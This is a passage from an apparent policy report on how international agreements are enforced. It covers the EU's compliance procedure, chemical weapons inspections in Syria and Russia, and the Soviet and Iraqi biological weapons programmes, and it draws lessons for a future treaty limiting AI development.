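Downs and two colleagues scored fifty environmental agreements for depth and for the strength of their enforcement provisions. Thirty-five had no such provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, ten named a specific sanction or other means of enforcement, and five were too vague to classify. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. For this test, the team measured depth by how far behaviour had changed since signature, including any change due to other causes, such as cheaper technology. The result shows that demanding agreements tend to contain penalties, but not that the penalties produced the compliance. Researchers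 have since studied that question with larger statistical comparisons of treaties.

The same agreements offer evidence on whether to start with many members or few. Fourteen began with broad membership, soft duties and no coercive enforcement. Seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted others later. The median agreement among the seven was 53 percent deeper, on a scale that Downs calls crude, and their membership grew by an average of 308 percent. Seven cases is a small sample, and Downs warns that the approach works only if the founding members gain substantially by cooperating among themselves. He also notes that a security agreement that leaves out the unwilling states may achieve almost nothing. An AI agreement without one of the leading developers could have the same problem.

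Downs and colleagues also reinterpret the managerial school's success with separate ballast tanks on oil tankers. The tanks prevented pollution by removing the opportunity for it, but owners still needed a reason to pay for them. The threat of detention helped provide one. A port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine.

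### Who will do the punishing?

Punishment also harms the punisher. A country that cuts off trade with a violator loses customers and suppliers, while everyone who benefits from the treaty gains if the violator complies again. Each member may therefore wait for another to act. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls this the sanctioners' dilemma.

He analyses it as a game between a possible violator, a powerful state that could punish it, and a third state that represents the rest of the world. Let *v* be the harm the breach does to the powerful state, *m* the material cost of imposing sanctions, and *p* the political damage if other countries oppose them. The powerful state will punish despite opposition if *v* is greater than *m* + *p*. If it expects support, *v* need only exceed *m*. A possible violator that expects punishment will comply if the sanctions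 would hurt it more than compliance would. Deterrence can therefore fail even when the available sanctions are severe enough, because the violator doubts that anyone will impose them.

Thompson is more optimistic than this might suggest. A large state may gain enough from the treaty to enforce it alone, and may want a reputation for toughness. International organisations can make enforcement less politically damaging by clarifying the rules and confirming that a breach occurred, so that other countries do not mistake it for aggression. They can also help countries share the material cost. When the United States led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, with the backing of the UN Security Council, other countries contributed money and supplies.

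He expects enforcement to work best when the punisher is much stronger than the violator and the breach is obvious. An AI agreement may meet neither condition. The violator could be one of the two or three strongest members, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether a data centre had carried out a forbidden training run. Concern for reputation may not make up for weak enforcement. Thompson was responding to Andrew Guzman, a law professor whose theory of compliance relies heavily on reputation. Even Guzman accepted that this concern often gives way when important security interests are at stake, and that pariah states have little reputation left to lose.

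Members could also punish a breach that never happened. If each side automatically answers an apparent violation with one of its own, a false alarm can set off a series of reprisals. Downs recommends requiring stronger evidence before punishment begins and making the penalty heavier to compensate. With AI the choice is difficult, because collecting evidence takes time and a violator that expects a quick, decisive lead has to be stopped early.

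Governments may also want weak penalties. Downs suggests that this is why the GATT's enforcement was so weak. Politicians wanted free trade most of the time, but they knew they might need to protect an industry in a severe recession. They accepted penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to bear when the pressure became intense. A government that may one day want a more powerful AI system than a treaty allows has a similar reason to keep the penalties mild.

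### Help first, penalties later

The European Union combines the two schools' methods. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg, 2002) describes its procedure as a ladder. The EU first gives members money to adapt, allows new members extra time, and issues guidance on unclear rules. If a country still appears to be in breach, the European Commission, the EU's executive, discusses the matter with it informally, which resolves cases that arose from misunderstanding. The Commission then sends a formal notice, then a detailed legal opinion, and finally takes the country to the European Court of Justice. Since 1993 the court has been able to fine a country that ignores its judgment.

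Most cases end early. Between 1978 and 2000, the European Commission sent the twelve longest-standing members 15,577 formal notices. About 38 percent of these cases reached a legal opinion, and 11 percent went to court. From 1997 to 2000, the Commission proposed daily fines in 21 cases, but fines had to be imposed in only one, over waste dumping in Crete.

These figures alone do not separate the effect of the threat from the effect of extra time and discussion. Comparison with the years before fines provides stronger evidence. The court's judgments were already binding, yet governments had ignored a growing number of them, some for many years. The backlog shrank only after the court gained the power to fine. One of the cases settled after that change involved an eleven-year-old judgment against France.

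Tallberg also found that both schools were partly right about why members broke the rules. The EU modelled its air pollution rules on German practice, so Germany had little to change, while Spain refused to carry them out because of the cost. The same agreement can be shallow for one member and deep for another, just as a limit on AI training would require no change from a country with no large developers. Finland's early breaches, by contrast, came largely from the Åland Islands, a semi-autonomous region with its own legislative powers. Once Finland found a way to handle this, the cases against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

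*Law and Order in the European Union*, a statistical analysis of violations from 1978 to 2002, finds that neither of the two theories can explain why some members break the rules more than others. It argues that an explanation must also consider how much autonomy governments have from their parliaments.

The EU's greatest advantage may be that its members don't have to accuse each other. They can, but almost never do, because they fear retaliation and diplomatic trouble. The Commission, which has no such fears, opened an average of more than 800 cases a year over two decades. Under the GATT, where only governments could complain, there were fewer than five cases a year, and under the WTO's early procedure about thirty. The comparison is rough because the organisations differ in size and number of rules, but it suggests that an AI agreement would benefit from an independent body with the power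 to bring cases.

Penalties do not always secure compliance, even when a neutral body approves them. The EU lost a WTO dispute over its ban on hormone-treated beef. It accepted the ruling and the other side's right to retaliate in proportion, but kept the ban. A penalty that only compensates the victim lets a member keep breaking the rule if it is willing to accept the penalty.

The European system would be hard to reproduce. Governments gave the Commission and the court independent powers, and both institutions expanded those powers over decades with help from national courts and from citizens and companies that brought complaints. Tallberg doubts that most governments want anything similar elsewhere. The members of the North American Free Trade Agreement, for instance, refused to hand over such powers in order to protect their sovereignty. A government that expected to break an AI agreement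 would have an even stronger reason to refuse, and it could do so while the agreement was still a draft.

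## Chemical weapons: what inspection and pressure did to a determined cheat

Of the three weapons bans introduced earlier, only the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors. By 2023, eight countries had destroyed every chemical weapon they had declared while those inspectors watched. One of the eight, Syria, also kept part of its arsenal, went on using poison gas in its civil war, and hid bombs and rockets that inspectors found only after a new government let them in. Other states accuse Russia, also one of the eight, of several poisonings and of using chemicals against Ukrainian troops.

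### How the Convention checks its members

Within thirty days of joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member must declare whether it has chemical weapons, how many, where they are and which plants made them. OPCW inspectors then check the declared stock and watch its destruction. They also routinely inspect civilian plants that handle chemicals on the Convention's three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some peaceful uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

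The ban covers more than the listed chemicals. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if its owner intends to poison people with it, so an air force may not drop chlorine from a helicopter, even though a waterworks may store it.

Routine inspections mostly cover what a member has declared. For hidden sites, the Convention provides for challenge inspections, which any member can demand anywhere on another member's territory. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), which compares nuclear and chemical inspectorates as models for AI, gives the notice period as 12 hours. The Executive Council, the 41 members that run the organisation between annual conferences, can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it may cover equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors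 reach the country before admitting them to the site.

No member is known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A government that demands one has to name a site, which may reveal how its spies learned of it. If the weapons are already gone, the accused state looks innocent. It may also respond with a demand of its own. An unused power can still deter, as Downs argued about punishment, but only if a would-be cheat believes someone would use it. Members did not demand a challenge inspection during eleven years of doubt about Syria, so that belief would now be hard to justify.

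The OPCW can investigate whether a reported attack involved chemical weapons, but for years it had no authority to say who was responsible. A joint team with the United Nations identified those responsible from 2015 until November 2017, when Russia vetoed the team's renewal. The following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

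The penalties are mild. The annual conference of members can suspend a state's rights, such as its vote, recommend sanctions to the other members, and refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It cannot fine or expel a member. Only the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto either.

### Trade with states outside

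The Convention also penalizes states that stay out by restricting their trade in chemicals. Members may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to non-parties, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. To export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party, members need a certificate from the buyer's government that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes. This is close to what Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting, since the ordinary benefits of trade depend on membership.

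The limits gave American chemical manufacturers a reason to support ratification. Before the US Senate voted in April 1997, they warned that staying out of the treaty could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. Their lobbying may not have been decisive, because Washington had promoted the treaty for years and had other reasons to join.

States with smaller chemical industries, or stronger military reasons to stay out, had less to fear. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have still not joined, and Syria stayed out for the Convention's first sixteen years. The limits did not cut off Syria's supplies either. In 2013 the German government disclosed that between 2002 and 2006 it had allowed firms to sell Syria more than 100 tonnes of chemicals that can be used to make sarin. It said it had believed they were for civilian use. Some, such as hydrogen fluoride, are not on any of the Convention's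 three schedules. Drafters left such chemicals off because industry needs them everywhere, which also makes them hard to withhold.

### The stocks that members declared

The eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria had the rest. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

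Both countries finished destroying their weapons years late. The Convention set a deadline of April 2007 and allowed an extension to April 2012. Russia missed the extended deadline by five years and the United States by eleven. Neither lost any rights as a result. Building safe destruction plants took longer and cost more than planned, and Americans who lived near the depots fought plans to burn nerve agent there. The United States paid about a billion dollars towards a Russian plant at Shchuchye, in the Urals region. This fits the managerial account, in which willing governments fall behind for practical reasons and money helps them catch up.

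The Convention's record also fits the enforcement school's suspicion that states promise what they were going to do anyway. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the Convention opened for signature. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, though that agreement never took effect. The Convention went further by requiring them to destroy everything with foreign inspectors present, but much of the tonnage belonged to governments that had already decided they could do without it.

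Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria had not decided that.

### Syria joins under threat

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from hundreds to more than 1,400. Syria blamed the rebels. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes, and on 14 September Syria acceded to the Convention to avert them, under pressure from both Russia and the United States (AFP, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria*, 2026). The Security Council unanimously endorsed the disarmament plan that month (UN News, *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*).

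After sixteen years outside the treaty, Syria changed course in less than four weeks. The legal arguments and offers of assistance had not changed in that time, so the threat must have been the main cause. Russia was also important because, as Assad's main protector, it could press him to accept the deal, which let him keep power.

*Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026) reports that an international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemicals from Syria during its civil war. American specialists neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material aboard a ship in the Mediterranean, and several other countries destroyed the rest on land. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared.

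Kimball describes the shipment as the vast majority of the arsenal. That is probably right, but nobody knows how large the arsenal was, because the figures came from the government that was hiding the rest of it.

### What inspectors suspected and what they could prove

The OPCW began to doubt Syria's declaration in 2014. *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (OPCW, 2026) listed 26 problems with it, seven of which had been resolved by May 2026. Several of the problems concerned large quantities of agents and munitions. Syria said it had used up or destroyed some of these before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but inspectors had no way to confirm this.

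The September 2013 plan let inspectors visit any site that another OPCW member linked to the weapons programme, unless the organisation's head judged the visit unwarranted. But they lacked reliable information about where to go, and the Syrian government did not want them to find anything. In November 2024 they carried out their eleventh round of inspections at two research centres near Damascus. After Assad fell a month later, the bombs turned out to be at other sites.

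Investigators had far more success in proving that Syria used chemical weapons. An attack leaves victims, craters, contaminated soil and pieces of the munition, which the attacker cannot remove from enemy territory. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. The joint UN team concluded that the Syrian government was responsible, partly because the sarin's chemistry matched the ingredients in Syria's stock. Syria's declaration of that stock was incomplete, but laboratories could make the comparison because Syria had handed over the chemicals it declared three years earlier.

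The OPCW's investigators later attributed more sarin and chlorine attacks to the Syrian air force, including one at Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. Their fifth report, published in January 2026, covered an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. According to the OPCW's summary, a helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine, which burst by a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital and injured 35 people the investigators could name. They identified the type of helicopter, the airbase it had left and the force that controlled it. The report came out more than nine years after the attack and a year after the government responsible had fallen.

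The use of chlorine also shows a limit to removing stocks. Syria needed chlorine to run its waterworks, so the international operation could not remove all of it. AI chips pose a similar problem because the same chips can serve permitted and forbidden purposes.

### What the penalties did

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, disclose the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017 and settle the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. No member had been punished this way before, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

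Assad's government still had not met any of the demands when it fell more than three years later. It had already endured American and European sanctions, and a vote in The Hague mattered little to it. Heavier measures required the Security Council's approval, but Russia and China had vetoed a sanctions resolution in February 2017. Wasil attributes the failure of stricter enforcement to Russia's protection of Syria.

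Some governments used force without the Council's approval. After Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it believed the attack had come from. Within a year, Syrian aircraft had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib and on Douma. The United States, Britain and France then bombed three sites linked to the weapons programme. Reported chemical attacks became very rare after that, although the United States accused Syria of one more, with chlorine, in May 2019.

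The second round of strikes may have deterred Assad, but he also had less use for gas by then because he was winning. The rebels in Douma agreed to leave within a day or so of the gas attack there, which gave the government control of the last rebel stronghold near the capital. We can't tell from this sequence which reason made him stop.

### After the government fell

The new authorities let inspectors set up a permanent office, interview the old programme's experts and copy its files. The OPCW soon had information about more than 100 sites that might have been involved in the programme, on top of the 26 that Assad had declared. In May 2026 its team visited several of these in central Syria and near the northern coast, and found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, chemicals and thousands of pages of documents. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’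 in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Britain's delegate called the find further proof that Assad had tried to deceive other countries.

In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production plant, two storage sites, an ingredient for nerve agents and a number of empty munitions, according to the UN transcript *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The American delegate said the munitions were bombs and rockets similar to those used in the chemical attacks on Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta. The discovery proves that the original declaration was false. It is still unknown how much sarin Assad had kept, and the empty munitions cannot show this.

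Finding the rest depends on people who know where it is, and on reaching it in time. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait for the area to become safe enough and did not arrive until late January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, and more than a dozen large containers at the site were empty. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were. The next day they said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The OPCW team saw pieces of metal there that might have come from gas cylinders.

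This could be a cover-up, but it is at least as likely that a weak state lost track of a dangerous site, since the same authorities were handing over boxes of documents and opened an investigation. War also made inspections harder. OPCW staff left Syria for several weeks in March 2026 because of threats in the region, and Syria's UN ambassador told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had forced inspectors to cancel visits. The OPCW has listed the equipment, training and expertise that Syria lacks. OPCW members have given or pledged more than €112 million for the Syrian missions since 2013, although Syria's declared chemicals came to less than 2 percent of the world total.

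Under the 2021 decision, Syria had to meet all the old demands before regaining its voting rights, and in May 2026 it had still not met any. But the members had voted the previous November to let the Executive Council take account of partial progress, while stating that this set no precedent, and the Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July. The force of the penalty depended on what the government wanted from other countries. Assad had done nothing to recover Syria's good standing, but it mattered to a new government seeking recognition and foreign money.

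Destruction began soon afterwards. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reported that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reported that on 26 November the Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile.

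Russia joined the consensus to restore Syria's rights, but its delegate told the United Nations Security Council in September that the OPCW had dragged the matter out for more than ten years for political reasons. The bombs are strong evidence against this. If the OPCW had closed the file earlier, as Russia wanted, it would have certified a false declaration.

### Russia, a violator with a veto

Russia's own record raises a harder problem, because nobody could threaten it as Washington threatened Assad.

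In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia's declared stock was gone, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. The Soviet Union had developed the Novichok agents in secret, and Russia never declared them. At Britain's request, the OPCW confirmed which chemical the attackers had used, without naming a culprit. Britain charged Russian military intelligence officers, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation.

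Russia denied any part in the Salisbury poisoning and suggested that Britain or another Western country might have made the nerve agent. Two of the suspects told Russian television that they were tourists who had come to see the city's cathedral. More than twenty countries together expelled over 150 Russian diplomats, and the United States imposed two rounds of sanctions.

Those measures did not prevent a repetition. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden found a Novichok agent in his samples, and the OPCW confirmed the result. Russia replied that its own doctors had found no poison. The European Union and Britain put sanctions on six officials and a research institute.

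A year later, 45 members used a milder procedure in the Convention to formally question Russia about the case. This was a clear example of the managerial method, but Russia responded by sending questions to its accusers.

Navalny died in an Arctic prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that tests on samples from his body had found epibatidine, a poison found in South American dart frogs. They said that only the Russian state had the means, motive and opportunity to give it to him in prison, and they reported Russia to the OPCW. The Kremlin called the accusation baseless. The evidence comes from laboratories working for governments opposed to Russia, and no OPCW inspector has examined the prison.

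The accusations about Ukraine concern use on a much larger scale. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, as well as tear gas, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. It also sanctioned several Russian bodies and companies. In November 2024 Wasil observed that the OPCW had opened no official investigation of the alleged violations. The OPCW did send experts at Ukraine's request, and they confirmed tear gas in samples from the front. They did not say who had fired it, and the OPCW's standing team for identifying perpetrators works only on Syria.

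Russia denies using chemical weapons in Ukraine and accuses Ukraine of using them. In November 2026, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW alleged that Western countries were supplying Kyiv with chemical agents (RIA Novosti, *Спонсоры Киева поставляют ему химоружие, заявил постпред России при ОЗХО*, 2026). Russia also hopes that OPCW experts will visit in 2027 to examine its claims about Ukrainian attacks (Fenin, *Следствие везли*, 2026).

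Moscow has lost some influence in the organisation. It failed to win re-election to the Executive Council in 2023 and has failed every year since. In November 2026 it received only 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с едиными политическим интересом* (Telyashev, 2026) reports the Russian ambassador's complaint that a political bloc now held more than a third of the seats.

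Russia has run for the seat four times and protested each defeat, which suggests that it cares about its standing. It may want the seat mainly to obstruct investigations, but that would also mean it expects them to hurt. It has also denied every charge and remained a member. So the Convention still puts some pressure on Russia, though too little to stop what its accusers describe. In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General expressed great concern at the growing number of alleged chemical attacks around the world (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025).

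### Where threats and technical help ran out

The 2013 threat worked where other governments could see whether Syria was complying. They would know at once if Syria refused to join, kept inspectors out or failed to deliver the chemicals it had declared. They could not see whether the declaration was complete, so nobody could say when Assad had cheated badly enough to justify an attack. The later air strikes were all responses to gas attacks, never to gaps in the declaration. This pattern fits Thompson's expectation that enforcement works best against obvious breaches.

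The enforcement school could correctly reply that other states never seriously punished Assad for hiding weapons, but it is hard to say what punishment would have been enough. Assad was fighting to stay in power and perhaps to stay alive, so any penalty short of defeat would have looked small next to losing the war. Chemical weapons were also worth more to him than to most governments, at least for driving people out of cellars and caves that ordinary bombs could not reach.

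The best evidence for the managerial school is the difference between the two Syrian governments. The OPCW offered both of them meetings, technical advice and repeated chances to correct the record. Assad's officials used the process to delay. Under their successors, the same process produced documents, witnesses and the bombs themselves, and the remaining obstacles are largely money, training and security. Technical help was effective once a government wanted to comply, but ten years of it did not persuade Assad to do so.

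The inspectors still reduced the harm Assad could do. The chemicals that left Syria in 2014 could have made a great deal of sarin, and most of the attacks that investigators confirmed after that date involved chlorine, which is far less deadly. A government that has to hide its stock also finds it harder to produce more. Nobody can calculate how many lives this saved, but the disarmament was partly effective even though Syria never fully complied.

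Even that much depended on Washington and Moscow pressing Syria together in 2013. Once Russia began to shield Assad, the Security Council could do little, and Russia has not needed another country to shield it. There may be no greater powers that can force the strongest members of an AI agreement to negotiate.

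## Biological weapons: what happened without inspection

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders approved a large expansion of their secret germ weapons programme. The programme ran for another twenty years. The Convention gives nobody the job of checking compliance, so it was defectors rather than inspectors who eventually exposed the programme.

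### What the Convention requires

The Convention bans germ and toxin weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. As with chemicals, whether something counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. Members may keep dangerous germs for medicine or defence in amounts that those uses justify, but the Convention does not specify the amounts. It also does not ban research. An earlier British draft did, and it provided for on-site verification. According to a history from the University of Maryland, the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they settled the final text.

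The United States had little reason to insist on inspections. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it, so the treaty did not require the country to give up anything it still wanted.

In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop pests from an aircraft and requested consultations under Article V, but the other members could not establish whether the accusation was true. Article VI lets members complain to the UN Security Council, and *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that they must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. The UN Secretary-General can investigate a reported attack without the Council's approval, but not secret production.

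Only Russia has ever used Article VI. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention confronting false allegations and disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes how Russia cited documents supposedly taken from captured Ukrainian laboratories as proof that American-funded work there broke the Convention. Members meeting in September 2022 reached no consensus on the charges, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022). Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. Ukraine still had no way to clear its name, because the Convention has no inspectors whose findings other states might have trusted.

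### The Soviet programme

The Soviet army began work on germ weapons in 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was stagnating, and some commanders thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits its revival largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Ovchinnikov argued that new genetic engineering techniques could produce much better weapons, and the leadership agreed in a secret decree of 1971. Leitenberg notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Moscow dropped its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons that same year.

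In 1973 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose plants also made medical and veterinary products. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the whole programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the Ministry of Defence, and another 10,000 on diseases of crops and livestock. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten fermenters four storeys high.

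Much of this comes from defectors and former staff, whose accounts did not always match other evidence. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, said the military planned to put smallpox and plague in SS-18 missiles. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whose 900-page history of the programme is summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that such a missile system was never completed or tested. American agencies also thought Alibek exaggerated how much the factories could make, although Western visitors to Stepnogorsk found an enormous capacity.

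The first strong public sign of the programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after someone failed to replace a ventilation filter. More than sixty people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources, including a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit infection from food. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation, and Soviet officials again blamed contaminated meat.

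Some Western scientists found that story plausible, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved it in 1994 by showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day. Inspectors with free access to the city in 1979 could probably have worked this out within weeks.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Many British and American officials had believed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. Pasechnik convinced them otherwise, and in May 1990 the two governments protested to Moscow. Alibek brought Moscow's draft denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what is written here is true", according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of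 Maryland.

The Soviet leadership then invited British and American experts to visit selected sites, after staff had hidden the movable evidence and memorised cover stories. Smithson writes that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ordered weapons work to resume once the visitors had gone. Between 1991 and 1994 the experts saw seven facilities and found chambers for testing explosives and aerosols, and far more protection against leaks than the stated research needed. In Smithson's judgement, Britain and the United States did not then press hard enough to close the programme.

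In January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation and promised to end it. A deputy foreign minister later said the offensive work had run from 1946 until March 1992. Alibek defected that year and described the programme in detail. But Russia soon began denying the programme again, and it has never let outsiders into its main military biological laboratories.

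### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

One explanation for the Soviet breach is that Moscow assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, inspections might have prevented the programme by reassuring Soviet leaders, as well as by threatening to expose them.

The United States gave the Soviets grounds for suspicion. In the late 1960s, American intelligence planted false hints that the country had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they think it may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Nixon's announcement did not clearly remove the suspicion. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer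 research, and complained that the visit had been superficial. At briefings, KGB officers had told every former Soviet weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed that the American programme was continuing.

The briefings are weak evidence of what the leaders believed. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas argues that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the Americans had really stopped, because they saw the raw reports, but may not have passed this on. This is an inference, since the Soviet documents are still secret. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the armed forces win funding, which is consistent with his argument.

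Ovchinnikov also had his own reasons for promoting the programme. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's leaders would give nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that he did more than anyone to win support for the programme. Several said he saw it mainly as a way to gain political power and steer money to scientists he favoured. Many of those interviewed also thought the weapons were meant for use against China, in which case American conduct mattered less.

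A direct test came in December 1991, when a Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites. Alibek later wrote that the trip convinced him the United States had no offensive programme. Smithson reports that when the team returned, military leaders asked its senior members for reports that would help persuade Yeltsin to keep the Soviet programme and conceal it. These officers evidently wanted the weapons by then, whatever the Americans were doing, though this does not show what Brezhnev believed in 1971.

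The false suspicion that the Americans had germ weapons probably helped supporters of the Soviet programme defend it more than it motivated them. A general who doubted the need for such weapons could not prove that the Americans had none. Inspections would have given doubters better evidence, but might not have settled the argument, because Soviet officials claimed that the American work had moved to universities and private companies. After more than a decade of research, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not say for certain why Moscow wanted the weapons.

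### Iraq: inspectors with a defeated host

Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so it was not yet a party when it built its biological weapons. About 500 people worked on them. Just before the Gulf War began in January 1991, Iraq filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax and two toxins, but it never used them.

Foreign intelligence agencies had warned of a programme but knew little about where it was. They failed to identify its main production plant, Al Hakam, so coalition aircraft did not bomb it. The aircraft did destroy a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with the weapons.

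After Iraq lost the war, the Security Council refused to lift sanctions until it had disarmed, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. The inspectors had a legal right to go anywhere without notice, and could request photographs from American U-2 spy planes. Saddam Hussein had the biological weapons destroyed before the inspectors could find them, but kept Al Hakam and disguised it as a factory for pesticide and animal feed. The programme's scientists had to sign a document accepting execution if they revealed what they had done.

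Trade records helped to expose the programme. Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, supposedly for its health ministry. This was far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq could not explain where much of it had gone. In July 1995 it admitted making biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. In August Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran the programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it admitted filling weapons with the agents and handed over a large collection of documents. UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam the following year.

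Smithson thinks this refutes the common view that biological inspections cannot work. It does show that inspectors can find a biological programme, but these inspectors had more power than any state is likely to accept voluntarily, and they still needed four years. Defeat and sanctions got them into the country. No outside power could force the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, and economic collapse did more than Western visits to stop the work there.

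Defectors made a great difference in both countries because they knew things that nobody could photograph. The buildings at Stepnogorsk did not look like a weapons factory from the outside. But defectors can be wrong or lie. In 2002 American intelligence stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological programme was active and larger than before 1991. Its claim about mobile weapons laboratories depended on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and found no such programme, but the United States and its allies had already made up their minds and invaded before the inspectors had finished. American investigators later confirmed that Iraq had no active programme, so inspection had given better information than the defector.

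### The protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet and Iraqi revelations persuaded members of the Convention to try to add verification. Government experts began studying the options after a conference in 1991, and formal talks on a protocol, or additional treaty, started in 1995. The protocol would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits to them. It would also have created an organisation that could investigate suspected breaches.

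In the summer of 1999, the BWC negotiators' *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (1999) still had square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around its headings for definitions, lists of germs and toxins, equipment and thresholds. In spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages.

That July the United States rejected both the text and the approach behind it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch a country determined to cheat, and that visits could reveal companies' secrets and details of American defences against germ attacks. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which some developing countries saw as a barrier to peaceful trade.

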